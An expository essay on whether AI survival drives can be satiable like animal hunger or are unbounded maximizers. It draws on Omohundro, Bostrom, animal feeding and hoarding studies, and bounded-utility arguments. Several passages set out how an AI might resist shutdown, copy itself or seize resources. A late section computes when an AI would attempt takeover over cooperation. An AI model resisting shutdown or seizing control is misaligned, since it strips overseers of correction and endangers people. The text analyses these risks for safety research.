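# Satiable and maximizing survival drives in artificial agents

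## What the two kinds of survival drive are

A survival drive is any disposition of an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a computer program, to act so that it goes on existing or operating, whatever the source of that disposition. The drive is satiable if it stops motivating the agent once a finite condition holds, and maximizing if it has no such condition built in. For example, an animal that has eaten its fill stops foraging, because its hunger fades as its energy store recovers. An expected-utility maximizer, which always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, would still gain from a larger store, because the surplus makes it a little less likely that a future shortage will end its work.

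Writers on AI safety have worried mostly about the maximizing drive. A system that protects itself without limit might disable its off-switch, copy itself onto other machines or take resources that people need. A maximizing drive can arise without anyone programming it in, so whether a system with a satiable drive would avoid these actions depends partly on where the maximizing drive comes from.

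### How a goal gives rise to self-protection

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the standard argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain drives, including self-protection and acquiring resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro's example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as it can against good players, and which can foresee some of the consequences of its actions. It can't win games while unplugged, so every future in which it is off scores very low by its only measure, and an action that keeps it running scores higher than one that lets someone unplug it. The robot therefore resists, although its designers gave it no instinct of self-preservation. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, added that neither the goal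 nor the architecture matters: neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms all have the same incentive once they are powerful enough. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarized the argument: a machine built to play good chess plays none when it is off, so it should try to stay on.

The argument has no natural stopping point. Suppose the robot expects to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running and none if it does not. Removing a one percent risk of shutdown then adds 100 games to its expected wins, and removing a further risk of one in a million adds a hundredth of a game. The gain shrinks at each step but stays above zero while any risk remains, and the robot will take the next precaution whenever the gain exceeds the wins it would give up to take it.

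A drive for resources arises in the same way. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) points out that the chess robot could use more computing power to run its algorithms and more money for chess books and tutors. Nothing in its utility function counts against theft, so it might break into computers or rob banks to get these resources. Omohundro also expected such systems to protect themselves by hardening their hardware, storing their data redundantly and spreading copies of themselves across distant places, all of which takes material and energy.

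In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares, then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expressed the part about resources mathematically. They divided a universe into regions, each in some state *sᵢ*, and defined the agent's total utility as the sum of its utilities for the regions, *U(s) = Σ Uᵢ(sᵢ)*. The agent acts in every region at each step. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. The agent chooses the feasible sequence of actions that leads to the final state with the highest *U*.

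Extra resources can only add to the list of feasible sequences, so they never make the best one worse. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, such as one where people live, and could harvest resources there using only what its other plans leave idle, without using any of it up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that the agent can add this harvest to its plan and lose nothing. It gains something whenever its best plan elsewhere needs the harvested resources. They concluded that such agents will tend to seize all available resources, and will trade with others only while trade gets them more than force would.

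The theorem is simple, as the paper says, and depends on the indifference assumption. It is also more relevant to resources than to survival, because the agent is outside the regions it acts on. The paper concedes that a better model would place the agent within those regions.

### Survival as a means and survival as an end

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is roughly that some subgoals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list of such subgoals includes survival, resources, better technology and the protection of the agent's own goals from change.

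Bostrom distinguishes between wanting to survive as a terminal goal and as an instrumental one. Humans seem to value survival for its own sake, which makes it a terminal goal for them. An artificial agent need not value its survival that way. But if its goal reaches some way into the future, and it could help achieve that goal by surviving, it has an instrumental reason to survive.

The difference shows when something else could do the agent's work. An agent that values survival only as a means to its goal might give up its present body without resistance if it could hand its task to an exact copy or to a successor agent (another system that it builds, or turns itself into, to carry on its work). Bostrom therefore thought that for software, keeping the goal intact is more basic than keeping any particular machine running. Omohundro was less willing to give up the original, arguing that a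 system can be surer of its own commitment to its goal than of any other system's.

Whether a survival drive is terminal doesn't determine whether it is satiable. An animal's wish to live may be terminal and still subside between meals. A designer could also give a machine a terminal wish to last as long as possible, which could never be satisfied.

The word "drive" also blurs the difference between a felt urge and a goal pursued as a means to something else. In psychology, a drive is a felt urge, such as hunger or thirst, that arises from a disturbance in the body. Bostrom objected that Omohundro's term suggests such urges in machines, when the argument needs only means-end reasoning. People file tax returns every year to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file them.

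### Homeostasis and satisficing

The psychological idea of a drive as a push comes from physiology. In the 1920s the American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" for the processes by which a body keeps internal conditions such as temperature, blood sugar and water roughly steady. These processes work by negative feedback, in which a departure from the normal value triggers a correction that weakens as the value returns. A homeostatic drive affects behaviour in the same way. Its strength depends on the gap between a variable's present level and a set point, and it vanishes at the set point. For many variables, an excess needs correcting as much as a deficit does. A body that is too hot sheds heat, whereas a maximizer of heat would keep it. However, the set point alone governs only how an animal responds to its present state, so an animal that also prepares for winter may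 keep storing food long after it is full.

The counterpart in the theory of choice is "satisficing", an idea from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. He argued in the 1950s that real decision makers lack the information and computing power to find the best option, so they set an aspiration level, look at options one after another and take the first that reaches it. *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956) describes an imaginary organism that needs only food and can only rest, explore and get food. It can do well without computing the best path through its surroundings, and Simon saw no need to assume it had a utility function. Later decision theory formalizes the idea as the threshold satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a fixed level. Satisficing is a rule about when to stop searching, while homeostasis concerns what makes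 an agent act. An agent may have either one without the other. A thirsty animal could in principle search for the best water hole, and a satisficer could set its threshold for a quantity that its body does not regulate.

### Four places for a limit

Calling a survival drive "bounded" tells the reader little unless the bound is specified. It could apply to at least four things: the level of resources the agent wants, how certain it wants to be of surviving, the length of time it cares about, and how much it will give up in other goods to survive.

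A bound on **level** caps the quantity of some resource. A robot with this bound charges its battery to 80 percent and then turns to something else. This is the bound that the fed animal suggests, and it is the easiest to write down. Bostrom showed that it may achieve little by itself. In his example, an expected-utility maximizer has the sole goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do and the checks use up nothing it values, it keeps checking and gathering resources for more checks.

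**Certainty.** The paperclip agent has no bound on risk, meaning no limit on how sure it wants to be. For survival, the natural quantity to limit is the hazard, which is the probability that the agent is destroyed or shut down in a given period if it has survived until then. An agent with a bound on risk might accept a hazard of one in a thousand per year and use no resources to lower it further. Without that bound, limiting what the agent wants in other respects gives little protection. Bostrom considered a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in one small volume of space, such as its home planet. It would still have reason to harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos, because it could use them to build ever stronger defences around the volume it values.

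Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments both depend on the agent having a goal that extends into the future. An agent that cares only about the next ten minutes has little reason to guard against a shutdown next year. A demand for certainty that is modest over a short horizon also becomes extreme over a long one. With a constant hazard of one percent a year, an agent has about a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years, a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a millennium. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting the millennium, it would have to reduce the yearly hazard to about one in ten thousand.

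Caring less about the distant future does not give an agent a time limit. Bostrom found that discounting future resources exponentially would not by itself make an agent stop expanding at some date, because the discount reduces the present value of a probe launched in a hundred million years by the same factor as the present value of the resources needed to launch it. A hard time limit is stricter, but it must also cover successor agents, or an agent with an expiry date could build a helper without one.

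An agent may want to survive but be unwilling to sacrifice certain other things to do so. Honeybees die when they sting in defence of the hive, so even evolved creatures do not always put their own survival first. Omohundro's chess robot has no such limit, because it values only chess and nothing else can weigh against staying on. Circumstances can also restrain an agent that has no such limit. Bostrom allowed that agents without efficient technology for gathering resources may often find that gathering more is not worth the effort, and that rivals may already hold what a latecomer would want. This restraint lasts only as long as the circumstances, whereas an agent that itself puts a high value on obeying its operators would hold back even when resistance had become easy.

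An agent can have some of the four bounds without the others. An animal may stop eating when it is full but still sacrifice almost any other interest to escape a predator. An engineer might cap how much energy a robot stores without specifying how certain the robot should be of keeping it. Or the engineer might limit the robot's task to one day but leave it free to do anything within that day to avoid interruption.

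### How far the argument reaches

Omohundro and Bostrom intended the convergence argument to cover capable goal-directed agents in general, including agents that do not begin as maximizers. Omohundro thought these would become maximizers by repairing inconsistencies in their preferences. In his 2008 talk he described an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending time and energy, and end up no better off by its own standards. Others can also exploit such inconsistencies for profit. He argued that an AI system that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for every weakness of this sort and repair it. By the expected utility theorem of microeconomics, the repaired agent would behave as if it maximizes the expectation of some utility function. Bostrom was more cautious about this step. An agent that expects to meet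 no clever bookmakers, or that declines to bet, loses little by leaving some incoherence in place and may save effort by doing so.

The theorem also does not specify the content of the utility function. For example, utility may level off when the battery is full. How this affects an agent's attitude to risk is a separate problem.

Others doubt that the argument applies to machines at all. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, an essay for the website Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that people imagine self-protecting machines because the only goal-directed agents they knew until recently were products of natural selection. Evolution favors survival and reproduction, so everything else an organism does depends on staying alive, and its goals persist across situations. A chess program's goal, by contrast, is confined to one game, perhaps to one move,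 and no chess engine resists when its user closes it just before checkmate. Boudry recommends that designers keep goals conditional and limited in time, so that a system pursues them only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. In the terms used above, he would rely mainly on a bound on time.

He concedes that he would expect AI systems to resist attempts to switch them off if they had to compete in a Darwinian contest without human supervision, or if they escaped and replicated in the wild.

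*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues a narrower form of the objection. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its designers gave it to search, so a strategy involving power cables is neither good nor bad for the program, because it isn't a move in that space. That seems right about ordinary chess engines, but Omohundro's robot has a model of the world that includes its plug, and a goal that covers all the games it might ever win.

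The charge of projection may not fit Bostrom's argument, which assumes no evolved instinct. His paper opens with a warning against reading human motives into machines. He and Boudry agree that a machine need not fear death, but they disagree about whether useful AI systems will have goals broad and lasting enough for means-end reasoning to make them protect themselves, as instinct does in animals.

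On a third view, a capable agent could have several drives that switch on and off, and it is wrong to picture it as maximizing a single goal. When water runs low, the agent looks for water; if water costs money, it finds paid work; once it has the water, it stops doing both. Defenders of this view, who do not claim that such an agent is harmless, argue that people can foresee when it will turn against them, for instance when it is thirsty and they stand between it and water. A maximizer, by contrast, might cooperate for decades and then defect because it has calculated a tiny advantage in the far future.

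Critics argue that if a satiable agent acts now to make future imbalances less likely, it is really a maximizer, and if it does not, it cannot steer distant events and will never be very powerful. Defenders reply that an agent can act on forecasts without trying to eliminate every risk, by intervening only when it predicts that some variable will leave its acceptable range. In effect, such an agent has a limit on acceptable risk as well as an acceptable range for each variable. Critics also expect competition to favour agents that pursue survival without limit, while defenders expect a predictable agent to find more trading partners.

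## How animals' survival drives switch off, and where they do not

Animals respond to present needs and also prepare for later ones, so their behaviour is evidence about whether a satiable drive can serve future needs without becoming a maximizing one. Biologists know most about feeding, because they have traced many of the signals that start and stop a meal in rats and mice.

### How a meal ends

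A person's stomach takes four to six hours to empty after a balanced meal, and hunger usually returns around then, according to a review by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Neural and hormonal mechanisms of appetite regulation during eating*. During a fast the stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which stimulates the AgRP neurons. These neurons are a small group of cells in the hypothalamus that drive an animal to look for food and eat it. When experimenters switch them on, mice take greater risks to get food. In extreme hunger the cells also dull pain.

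Eating triggers the signals that end a meal. Food stretches the stomach wall, and the vagus nerve signals this stretch to the brainstem. The intestine releases hormones such as cholecystokinin and peptide YY, which suppress appetite. In mice, stretch does more than nutrients to end a meal. *The Gut-Brain Axis, the Human Gut Microbiota and Their Integration* describes an experiment in which Phillips and Powley isolated the effect of stretch in rats. They closed the outlet of the stomach to keep anything from reaching the intestine, and used salt water instead of food. Stretch alone produced a signal to stop eating in less than three minutes. Later, as the body uses up the glucose from a meal, the AgRP neurons gradually become active again.

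Ly, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem*, showed that signals from the mouth and gut suppress appetite at different times. They recorded from awake mice in the part of the brainstem that receives signals from the vagus nerve. When they pumped 1.5 millilitres of liquid food straight into the stomach, PRLH neurons began to respond after about three and a half minutes and peaked after about 16. When hungry mice drank the food instead, the same neurons responded within seconds. Their activity rose with each burst of licking, fell after it, and no longer tracked the total amount eaten. Taste accounted for much of this fast response. A calorie-free sweetener also produced it, and in mice with a severely impaired sense of taste, the response to glucose was about a sixth of normal.

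The team then switched the PRLH neurons on with light. When they did this while a mouse was licking, its average burst fell from 111 licks to 23. Stimulating the neurons between bursts did not change how much the mouse drank, even with ten times as many pulses. Another group, the GCG neurons, responded to stretch in the gut, tracked the amount eaten and produced satiety that lasted tens of minutes. PRLH neurons therefore slow a meal, and GCG neurons help to end it and delay the next one.

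### Acting before the need arises

A mouse stops eating before its body has absorbed most of the food. This works because the food's taste and the stretching of the stomach usually predict how much energy the mouse will absorb.

AgRP neurons, the hunger cells, fall quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite, and they stay quiet through the meal. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* proposes that the mouse still eats because the neurons send out a long-lasting chemical signal, which keeps working after the cells have gone quiet. Smell can also prepare an animal to stop eating. In *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety*, Bulk, Schmehr and colleagues (2025) traced a pathway in male mice from the brain's smell centre to a region called the medial septum. Activating this pathway just before a meal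 made lean mice eat less, but had no effect on mice that had become obese on a rich diet.

Water balance works in a similar way. The hormone vasopressin makes the kidneys hold on to water. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) describes two brain circuits that adjust vasopressin release when an animal eats or drinks, before the blood's water level detectably changes.

The neuroscientist Peter Sterling built a general theory on such cases. In *Allostasis* (2012), he argued that regulation exists to promote survival and reproduction, not to hold the body constant. Correcting errors after they occur is wasteful, so an efficient brain predicts needs and prepares to meet them. For example, an animal moves to a warmer place before it cools, and to a cooler one before it sweats. Sterling called this predictive regulation allostasis. *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement*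 reports that critics think he misread Cannon, who knew that normal values vary, and doubt that the new word adds anything to "homeostasis". The dispute is largely about the word, since few deny that brains anticipate needs.

In Sterling's account, a growing need produces something like anxiety, which lasts until the animal meets the need. The animal then feels a brief pleasure, which fades before the next anxiety begins. An animal with satiable drives is therefore seldom idle, because another drive takes over when one stops. But the needs in these examples, tonight's cold or the salt in the present meal, are small and near-term. Anticipating them takes limited effort, so they are weak evidence of how an animal responds to dangers it can never fully remove.

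### Why small birds stay lean

In winter, a great tit survives each night on fat it put on during the day, and extra fat would help it through a storm. Yet birds often keep their reserves below the maximum. The usual explanation, which *Evidence of the Trade-Off between Starvation and Predation Risks in Ducks* sets out, is that a heavier bird flies less well and is easier for predators to catch.

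Let *S(f)* be the probability that a bird with fat store *f* starves during the winter, and *P(f)* the probability that a predator kills it. As the store grows, *S* falls and *P* rises. If both risks are small enough to add together, the bird's best store is where a little more fat would reduce starvation risk by as much as it increased predation risk, or −*S′(f)* = *P′(f)*. If another gram would cut starvation risk from 5 to 4 percent but raise predation risk from 3 to 6 percent, the bird is safer without it.

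A natural experiment in Britain fits this account. Pesticides made sparrowhawks, the great tit's main predator, scarce in the mid-twentieth century, but the hawks later recovered. Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins, in *Predation risk and the cost of being fat* (1995), compared great tits' weights since 1950 with these changes in sparrowhawk numbers. The tits were heavier while hawks were scarce and lighter once the hawks had returned. The difference arose because individual tits adjusted their weight, not because hawks killed the heavier ones.

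The climate also changed over those decades, and *Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland* links the falling weights to that change, since a bird needs less fat in a mild winter. In an experiment reported in *diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk*, researchers automatically weighed individual wild great tits while exposing them to model sparrowhawks. The tits put on their daily fat later, which kept them light for more of the day. In *Strategy and constraint in the winter fattening response to temperature*, Gosler concluded from theory, correlations and experiments that great tits optimize their fat rather than maximize it.

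The best amount of fat also changes with circumstances. *Beyond Circannual Fattening* reports that high-mountain snowfinches carry the most fat in midwinter and lose much of it between February and March. This pattern fits a high risk of starvation and a low risk of predation, although the researchers inferred the low predation risk from other studies rather than measuring it.

These birds have a bound on level, but the findings do not show that they want survival itself only in moderation. A bird that maximized its chance of reaching spring would also stop gaining fat at the point where the two risks balance. The birds limit their fat because carrying more is dangerous, and they carry more when the danger recedes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) recommends copying selected beneficial properties of brains into AI systems, but a machine with a copy of the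 great tit's appetite and no danger comparable to predation would lack part of what keeps the bird lean.

Foraging involves the same kind of trade-off. Animals often give up some food to feed in the safer of two places, according to *Foraging Decisions in Risk-Uniform Landscapes* (Eccard and Liesenjohann, 2008). If the whole landscape is equally dangerous, an animal can only decide how much to forage. Wild Syrian hamsters limit their foraging time, leaving their burrows to forage for about 90 minutes a day, at dawn and dusk, according to *RFamide-related Peptide-3 and the Trade-off between Reproductive and Ingestive Behavior*. A hamster can't reduce its hazard to zero by staying below ground, because it would starve.

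### Gambling when food runs short

If hunger makes animals bolder, it might also make them choose riskier food sources. Suppose a small bird needs ten more seeds before dark to survive the night. One feeder always gives eight seeds, and another gives four or twelve with equal probability, which also averages eight. The bird will starve if it uses the steady feeder but has an even chance of surviving if it uses the variable one. If it needed only six seeds, it would be safe with the steady feeder and would starve half the time with the variable one. This is the reasoning behind the energy-budget rule, under which an animal should avoid variable food when it expects to meet its needs and seek it when it expects to fall short.

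Caraco and colleagues tested yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, with feeders of this kind. Juncos taking in plenty of energy preferred the steady feeder, while those running an energy deficit preferred the variable one. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes this experiment as the effective start of the field.

Later results have been mixed, and *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* reports that an extensive literature testing the rule gives it only weak support. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* describes a typical mixed result. When travel between patches of food was quick, rats spent less time in patches with variable rewards than in steady ones with the same average. When travel was slow, which made food harder to get, they spent equal time in both. They became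 less averse to risk, as the rule predicts, but did not come to prefer the variable patches.

Part of the trouble may be that researchers have read the rule as a simple switch. Lim and colleagues argued that an animal should become indifferent to risk when its need for food is very high or very low. A bird that needs thirty seeds dies at either feeder, and a bird that needs two survives at both. An experiment that starves its animals too little or too much could therefore miss the effect.

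Where the rule does hold, it describes an animal that needs a finite amount of food and maximizes its chance of survival. The junco's need for ten seeds limits how much it eats, but also makes it reckless when hungry. An observer who knew only that the junco stops eating at ten seeds could not predict how much risk it would take to get them.

### What selection rewards

Animals that plainly do not maximize survival are easier to find among species that breed only once. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate intensely for a few weeks in their first year and then die because stress hormones cause their immune systems to collapse. Pacific salmon stop feeding on their way upriver, use up their reserves travelling and spawning, and die soon afterwards.

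Natural selection favours such lives because it acts through the number of descendants an animal leaves. Biologists calculate an animal's expected number of offspring as *R = Σ l(x)m(x)*, where *l(x)* is the probability of surviving to age *x* and *m(x)* is the number of offspring produced at that age. Survival increases this sum only by allowing more reproduction. Suppose one salmon uses all its energy to breed once, leaves four surviving offspring and dies. Another saves enough energy to have a 20 percent chance of returning the next year, but leaves only two offspring each time it breeds. Even if it can repeat this indefinitely, it leaves 2.5 offspring on average, so selection will favour the salmon that breeds once and dies.

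Sterling (2018), in *Predictive regulation and human design*, used the same sum to explain why humans live longer than chimpanzees. A forager's child eats more than it brings in until about the age of 20, and parents can't cover the whole shortfall alone. Grandparents help by gathering and hunting into their sixties, which lets the parents have their next child sooner. On this view, selection extended human survival because older people's food helped their grandchildren to live.

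An animal need not know that selection favors survival only as a means to reproduction. Its hunger and fear may make it want food and safety for their own sake, so its survival drive can be terminal in the sense used earlier. A salmon gives up its life to reproduce, which shows how far survival and reproduction can diverge. But this gives little reason to think that evolved drives are moderate, because selection favors reproduction without any upper limit.

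### Hoarding without hunger

Animals stop eating when they are full, but they often keep collecting food. *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior* distinguishes eating food from seeking and storing it, which secure energy for later. The conditions, hormones and brain regions that control seeking and storing differ from those that control eating.

When food returns after a fast, Syrian hamsters hoard more but do not eat more. Meanwhile, they live off their fat and use less energy. *Increased Feeding and Food Hoarding following Food Deprivation* reports that Brandt's voles increased either their feeding or their hoarding after a fast, depending on the setting in which researchers returned their food. Both behaviors were accompanied by activity in the brain's dopamine system, which is involved in motivation and reward.

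In willow tits, hoarding depends more on the season than on the last meal. *Seasonal changes in the hippocampal formation of hoarding and non-hoarding tits* reports that the birds' rates of eating were highest from October to April, but their hoarding peaked sharply in September, just before that period.

Weight limits how much fat a tit can carry, but stored food adds nothing to its weight, so a hoarder can store far more food than it could carry on its body. Hoarding does take time, though, and thieves find some of the food, and the bird has to find the rest again. Hoarding also isn't the only way to survive a northern winter. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* describes two entirely different strategies within the tit family, whose members are otherwise much alike. A full stomach doesn't stop hoarders, but they do stop, since willow tits store much less food outside the autumn.

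### Killing more than they eat

Predators sometimes kill far more than they can eat, which biologists call surplus killing. At two islets in a national park in Patagonia, researchers counted at least 961 dead Magellanic penguins during the 2025–2026 breeding season, 887 of them adults. The killer had bitten their necks and eaten little or nothing of them. Fresh tracks, fresh droppings and direct sightings pointed to a puma. *Surplus Killing of Magellanic Penguins Spheniscus magellanicus by Puma Puma concolor* puts the dead at a minimum of 3.52 percent of the park's breeding adults. One season earlier, the researchers had found only four dead adults with such injuries.

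Some apparent surplus killing is food storage. *Fishing behavior in the red fox* describes a male fox that caught many carp spawning in shallow water and ate few of them at the time. He hid the fish, and he did not object when a female, probably his mate and nursing young, took some of them. *Corkscrew Seals* notes that in most reported cases the predator either meant to eat the prey later or gained practice in hunting. The grey seal in that study does not fit the storage explanation well. He killed young seals, ate a little of each and did not go back for the rest, and the researchers could not say why.

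Killing can also remove a rival. Sunde and colleagues found that predators had left 7 of 19 killed foxes entirely uneaten, compared with none of 15 hares and 1 of 44 roe deer. *Lethal interactions among forest‐grouse predators are numerous, motivated by hunger and carcasses* takes this difference as consistent with the removal of competitors. The sample of foxes is small, and predators may find fox meat less appealing than hare, but killing a fox still reduces later competition for hares.

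Killing more than can be eaten does not require a plan. In one set of experiments, *Cordylophora caspia*, a brainless relative of jellyfish, killed more than 80 percent of the small crustaceans around it at every prey density, which was more than it could eat. *Effect of salinity on the feeding behavior of Cordylophora caspia* leaves open whether it would have eaten some of them later. An animal like this keeps killing because prey keep touching its stinging cells, which satiety does not switch off. Something similar may happen when a puma is among nesting penguins. A puma's hunt usually ends with one kill because the other prey escape, but in a colony of flightless birds they don't.

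### When satiety fails

The mechanism that ends a meal can also fail. Labrador retrievers often become fat, and Raffan and colleagues looked for genes that might explain why. In *A Deletion in the Canine POMC Gene Is Associated with Weight*, they report that some Labradors lack 14 letters of DNA in POMC, a gene whose products help to suppress appetite. The faulty version made up 12 percent of the copies of the gene in the breed, so about 23 percent of Labradors would carry at least one if they mated at random. Each faulty copy was associated with an increase in body weight of a third of a standard deviation, and carriers were more interested in food. The findings come from at least 210 Labradors, and *The Genetic Basis of Obesity and Related Metabolic Diseases* notes that the team found the same pattern in at least 196 flat-coated retrievers.

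The original reports on appetite came from owners, and some dogs may be fat because their owners overfeed them. Later experiments avoided this problem by testing the dogs directly. According to *Low resting metabolic rate and increased hunger*, carriers kept trying for longer to reach a piece of sausage. They also used less energy at rest, so their weight does not come from appetite alone.

The mutation is more common in Labradors chosen as assistance dogs than in those kept as pets, possibly because trainers reward dogs with food and a dog that is always hungry will keep working for it. If so, people have been unintentionally selecting against satiety.

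Diet can weaken the signals that stop an animal from eating, even when its genes are normal. Sun and colleagues report that a long-term high-fat diet makes the vagus nerve less sensitive to these signals in rodents. Satiety depends on particular cells and molecules working properly in roughly the conditions in which they evolved, and it can fail while the drive to eat continues at full strength.

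### Stockpiling and extermination in humans

People's hunger subsides after a meal, and their fear subsides when the danger has passed. Sterling thinks that in the conditions they evolved in, people were as moderate as other animals, which "tend neither to overeat nor over-forage". He writes that foragers today meet their needs in relatively few hours a week and have plenty of time left for music and ceremony. His essay argues from other people's findings and relies on a single book for this claim. Still, the claim is hard to reconcile with the idea that all humans hoard by nature.

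Farming peoples, however, do store grain, and some have wiped out the predators around them. Foresight might explain this. A farmer who has just eaten is not hungry but can imagine being hungry in spring. Suppose that one harvest in ten fails, independently of the others. A village with one year's grain in reserve runs out only if two harvests fail in a row, a one-in-a-hundred chance. A second year's reserve reduces this to one in a thousand. Every extra year of grain makes famine less likely, and the farmer feels no bodily signal to stop storing it. By the same reasoning, a shepherd who is safe today might want to be rid of every wolf in the district.

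The animals already described show that stockpiling doesn't require such reasoning. A hamster raised in a laboratory will hoard although it has never lived through a winter. Foragers show that reasoning alone doesn't lead to large stores. They remember where edible tubers grow and when to dig them, and hunters go on improving their skills until about the age of 45, but a band that moves camp every few weeks can't take a granary along. Foresight seems to lead to large stores only where people are settled and can store food easily. A granary, like the tit's cache, removes a burden that had kept the store small.

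People may then keep storing food for other reasons. Peoples of the Pacific coast of North America dried great quantities of salmon, and their leaders gained rank by giving away food and goods at feasts known as potlatches. A household that stores only against famine can stop when another basket of fish would take more effort than the extra safety is worth, but a household competing for rank has to outdo its neighbours, however much they have. People may also store food to raise more children or feed an army. These motives are difficult to separate from foresight in the historical record, because settled societies with large stores usually had all of them at once. But the motives that depend on outdoing someone else set the weakest limit on how much people store.

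Much modern excess has little to do with planning. Sterling proposes that the brain rewards outcomes that are better than it predicted, and that modern life offers fewer small surprises of this sort, so people get them from larger amounts of the same thing, such as food or drugs. He does not test this hypothesis directly, but it fits the fact that overeating shortens life. Someone who used foresight to maximize survival would eat less.

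Foresight plays a larger part in the extermination of predators. People had killed the last wolves in Britain and Ireland by the end of the eighteenth century, and by the middle of the twentieth, bounties and government hunters had removed wolves from almost all of the United States outside Alaska. Fear alone can't explain campaigns that lasted for generations and used taxes from people who had never met a wolf. Wolves took sheep and deer far more often than they attacked people, so competition for meat explains the choice of target better than a general wish to be safe. Mammals that kill foxes and leave them uneaten may also be removing competitors, but without a plan.

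Smallpox eradication is a purer case of risk elimination, because rank and competition for food explain little of it. Countries that had eliminated the disease at home helped pay to eradicate it elsewhere, partly so that they could stop vaccinating, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. People had foreseen a danger and reduced it to almost nothing because they could do so at a price they were willing to pay.

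They do not treat every danger this way. In 1995 the US government began returning wolves to Yellowstone National Park, although nearby ranchers expected to lose livestock. Officials could foresee these losses as well as earlier generations of wolf hunters could, but they accepted the losses because they also wanted wolves in the park.

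## Why capping utility does not cap an agent's concern with risk

An agent with several aims may accept some danger for the sake of another aim, as officials did when they returned wolves to Yellowstone despite the risk to livestock. An agent that wants only to survive has no other aim to limit its pursuit of safety. A designer might try to moderate such an agent with a bounded utility function, under which no outcome is worth more than a fixed amount. The bound limits how much the agent values the best outcome, but not what it will do to make that outcome more likely.

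Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it survives the next hundred years and 0 if it does not. If it survives with probability *p*, its expected utility is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so maximizing expected utility means maximizing the probability of survival. The agent prefers a 99.99 percent chance of surviving to a 99.9 percent chance, and it can raise its expected utility as long as some resource would reduce a remaining threat.

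*Mild optimization*, an entry on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, makes the same argument about a harmless-sounding task. An AI's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But the AI can't be completely sure that the first car is pink, and it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars made it slightly more likely that at least one car was pink, that would be the best plan. The entry adds that an agent will use up all the energy in the universe if it can always slightly improve its prospects by spending one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule). This holds however small the improvement is, and whether or not utility has a maximum.

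Lowering the cap doesn't reduce an agent's concern with risk. An expected-utility maximizer makes the same choices if a designer multiplies all its utilities by the same positive number, so an agent that scores survival at 1 will take the same precautions as one that scores it at a million, provided their other utilities differ by the same factor.

Capping the level of a resource does not cap an agent's concern with risk either, as Bostrom showed with his paperclip agent. A robot that wants its battery at 80 percent and no higher may still want a second battery, a private generator or a guard on the power line in case of a power cut.

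An agent's utility can approach a ceiling without ever reaching it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an agent that can choose when to collect a single reward. The reward is 1 − 1/*t* at step *t*, and the agent does not discount later rewards. It would get 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, so the agent has no best time to collect it, even though its utility never exceeds 1.

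### What a cap does change

A cap makes an agent less willing to gamble a good position for a better one. Suppose an AI system has a 95 percent chance of surviving if it cooperates with people, and a 60 percent chance of succeeding if it tries to seize control, with failure leading to its destruction. If it cares only about survival, it will cooperate, since 0.95 is more than 0.6. If its utility grows with its resources, and control would be worth ten times as much as survival alone, the attempt has an expected utility of 6, compared with 0.95 for cooperation.

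Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AI systems that could plausibly threaten humanity but could not be confident of succeeding. He proposes that how likely such a system is to be aggressive depends mainly on how much utility it expects from cooperating compared with fighting. An agent whose wants take few resources to satisfy can get most of what it wants through cooperation, which gives it a reason to avoid a risky conflict.

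The restraint lasts only while conflict is riskier than cooperation. If the chance of seizing control safely rose from 60 to 97 percent, the agent in the example would switch from cooperation to conflict for a gain of two percentage points. A cap may therefore make a weak system more cooperative but have little effect on a strong one.

### When the cost of safety stops the agent

Costs can stop an agent from reducing its risk further where a cap on utility does not. In an example with made-up numbers, an agent wants to survive for 100 years and faces a hazard of 1 percent a year. Each unit of some resource, such as a backup site, halves the hazard. With *n* units, the agent's chance of survival is (1 − 0.01/2ⁿ)¹⁰⁰.

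| Units | Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving 100 years | Gain from the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.366 | – |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.606 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.779 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.882 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.939 | 0.057 |
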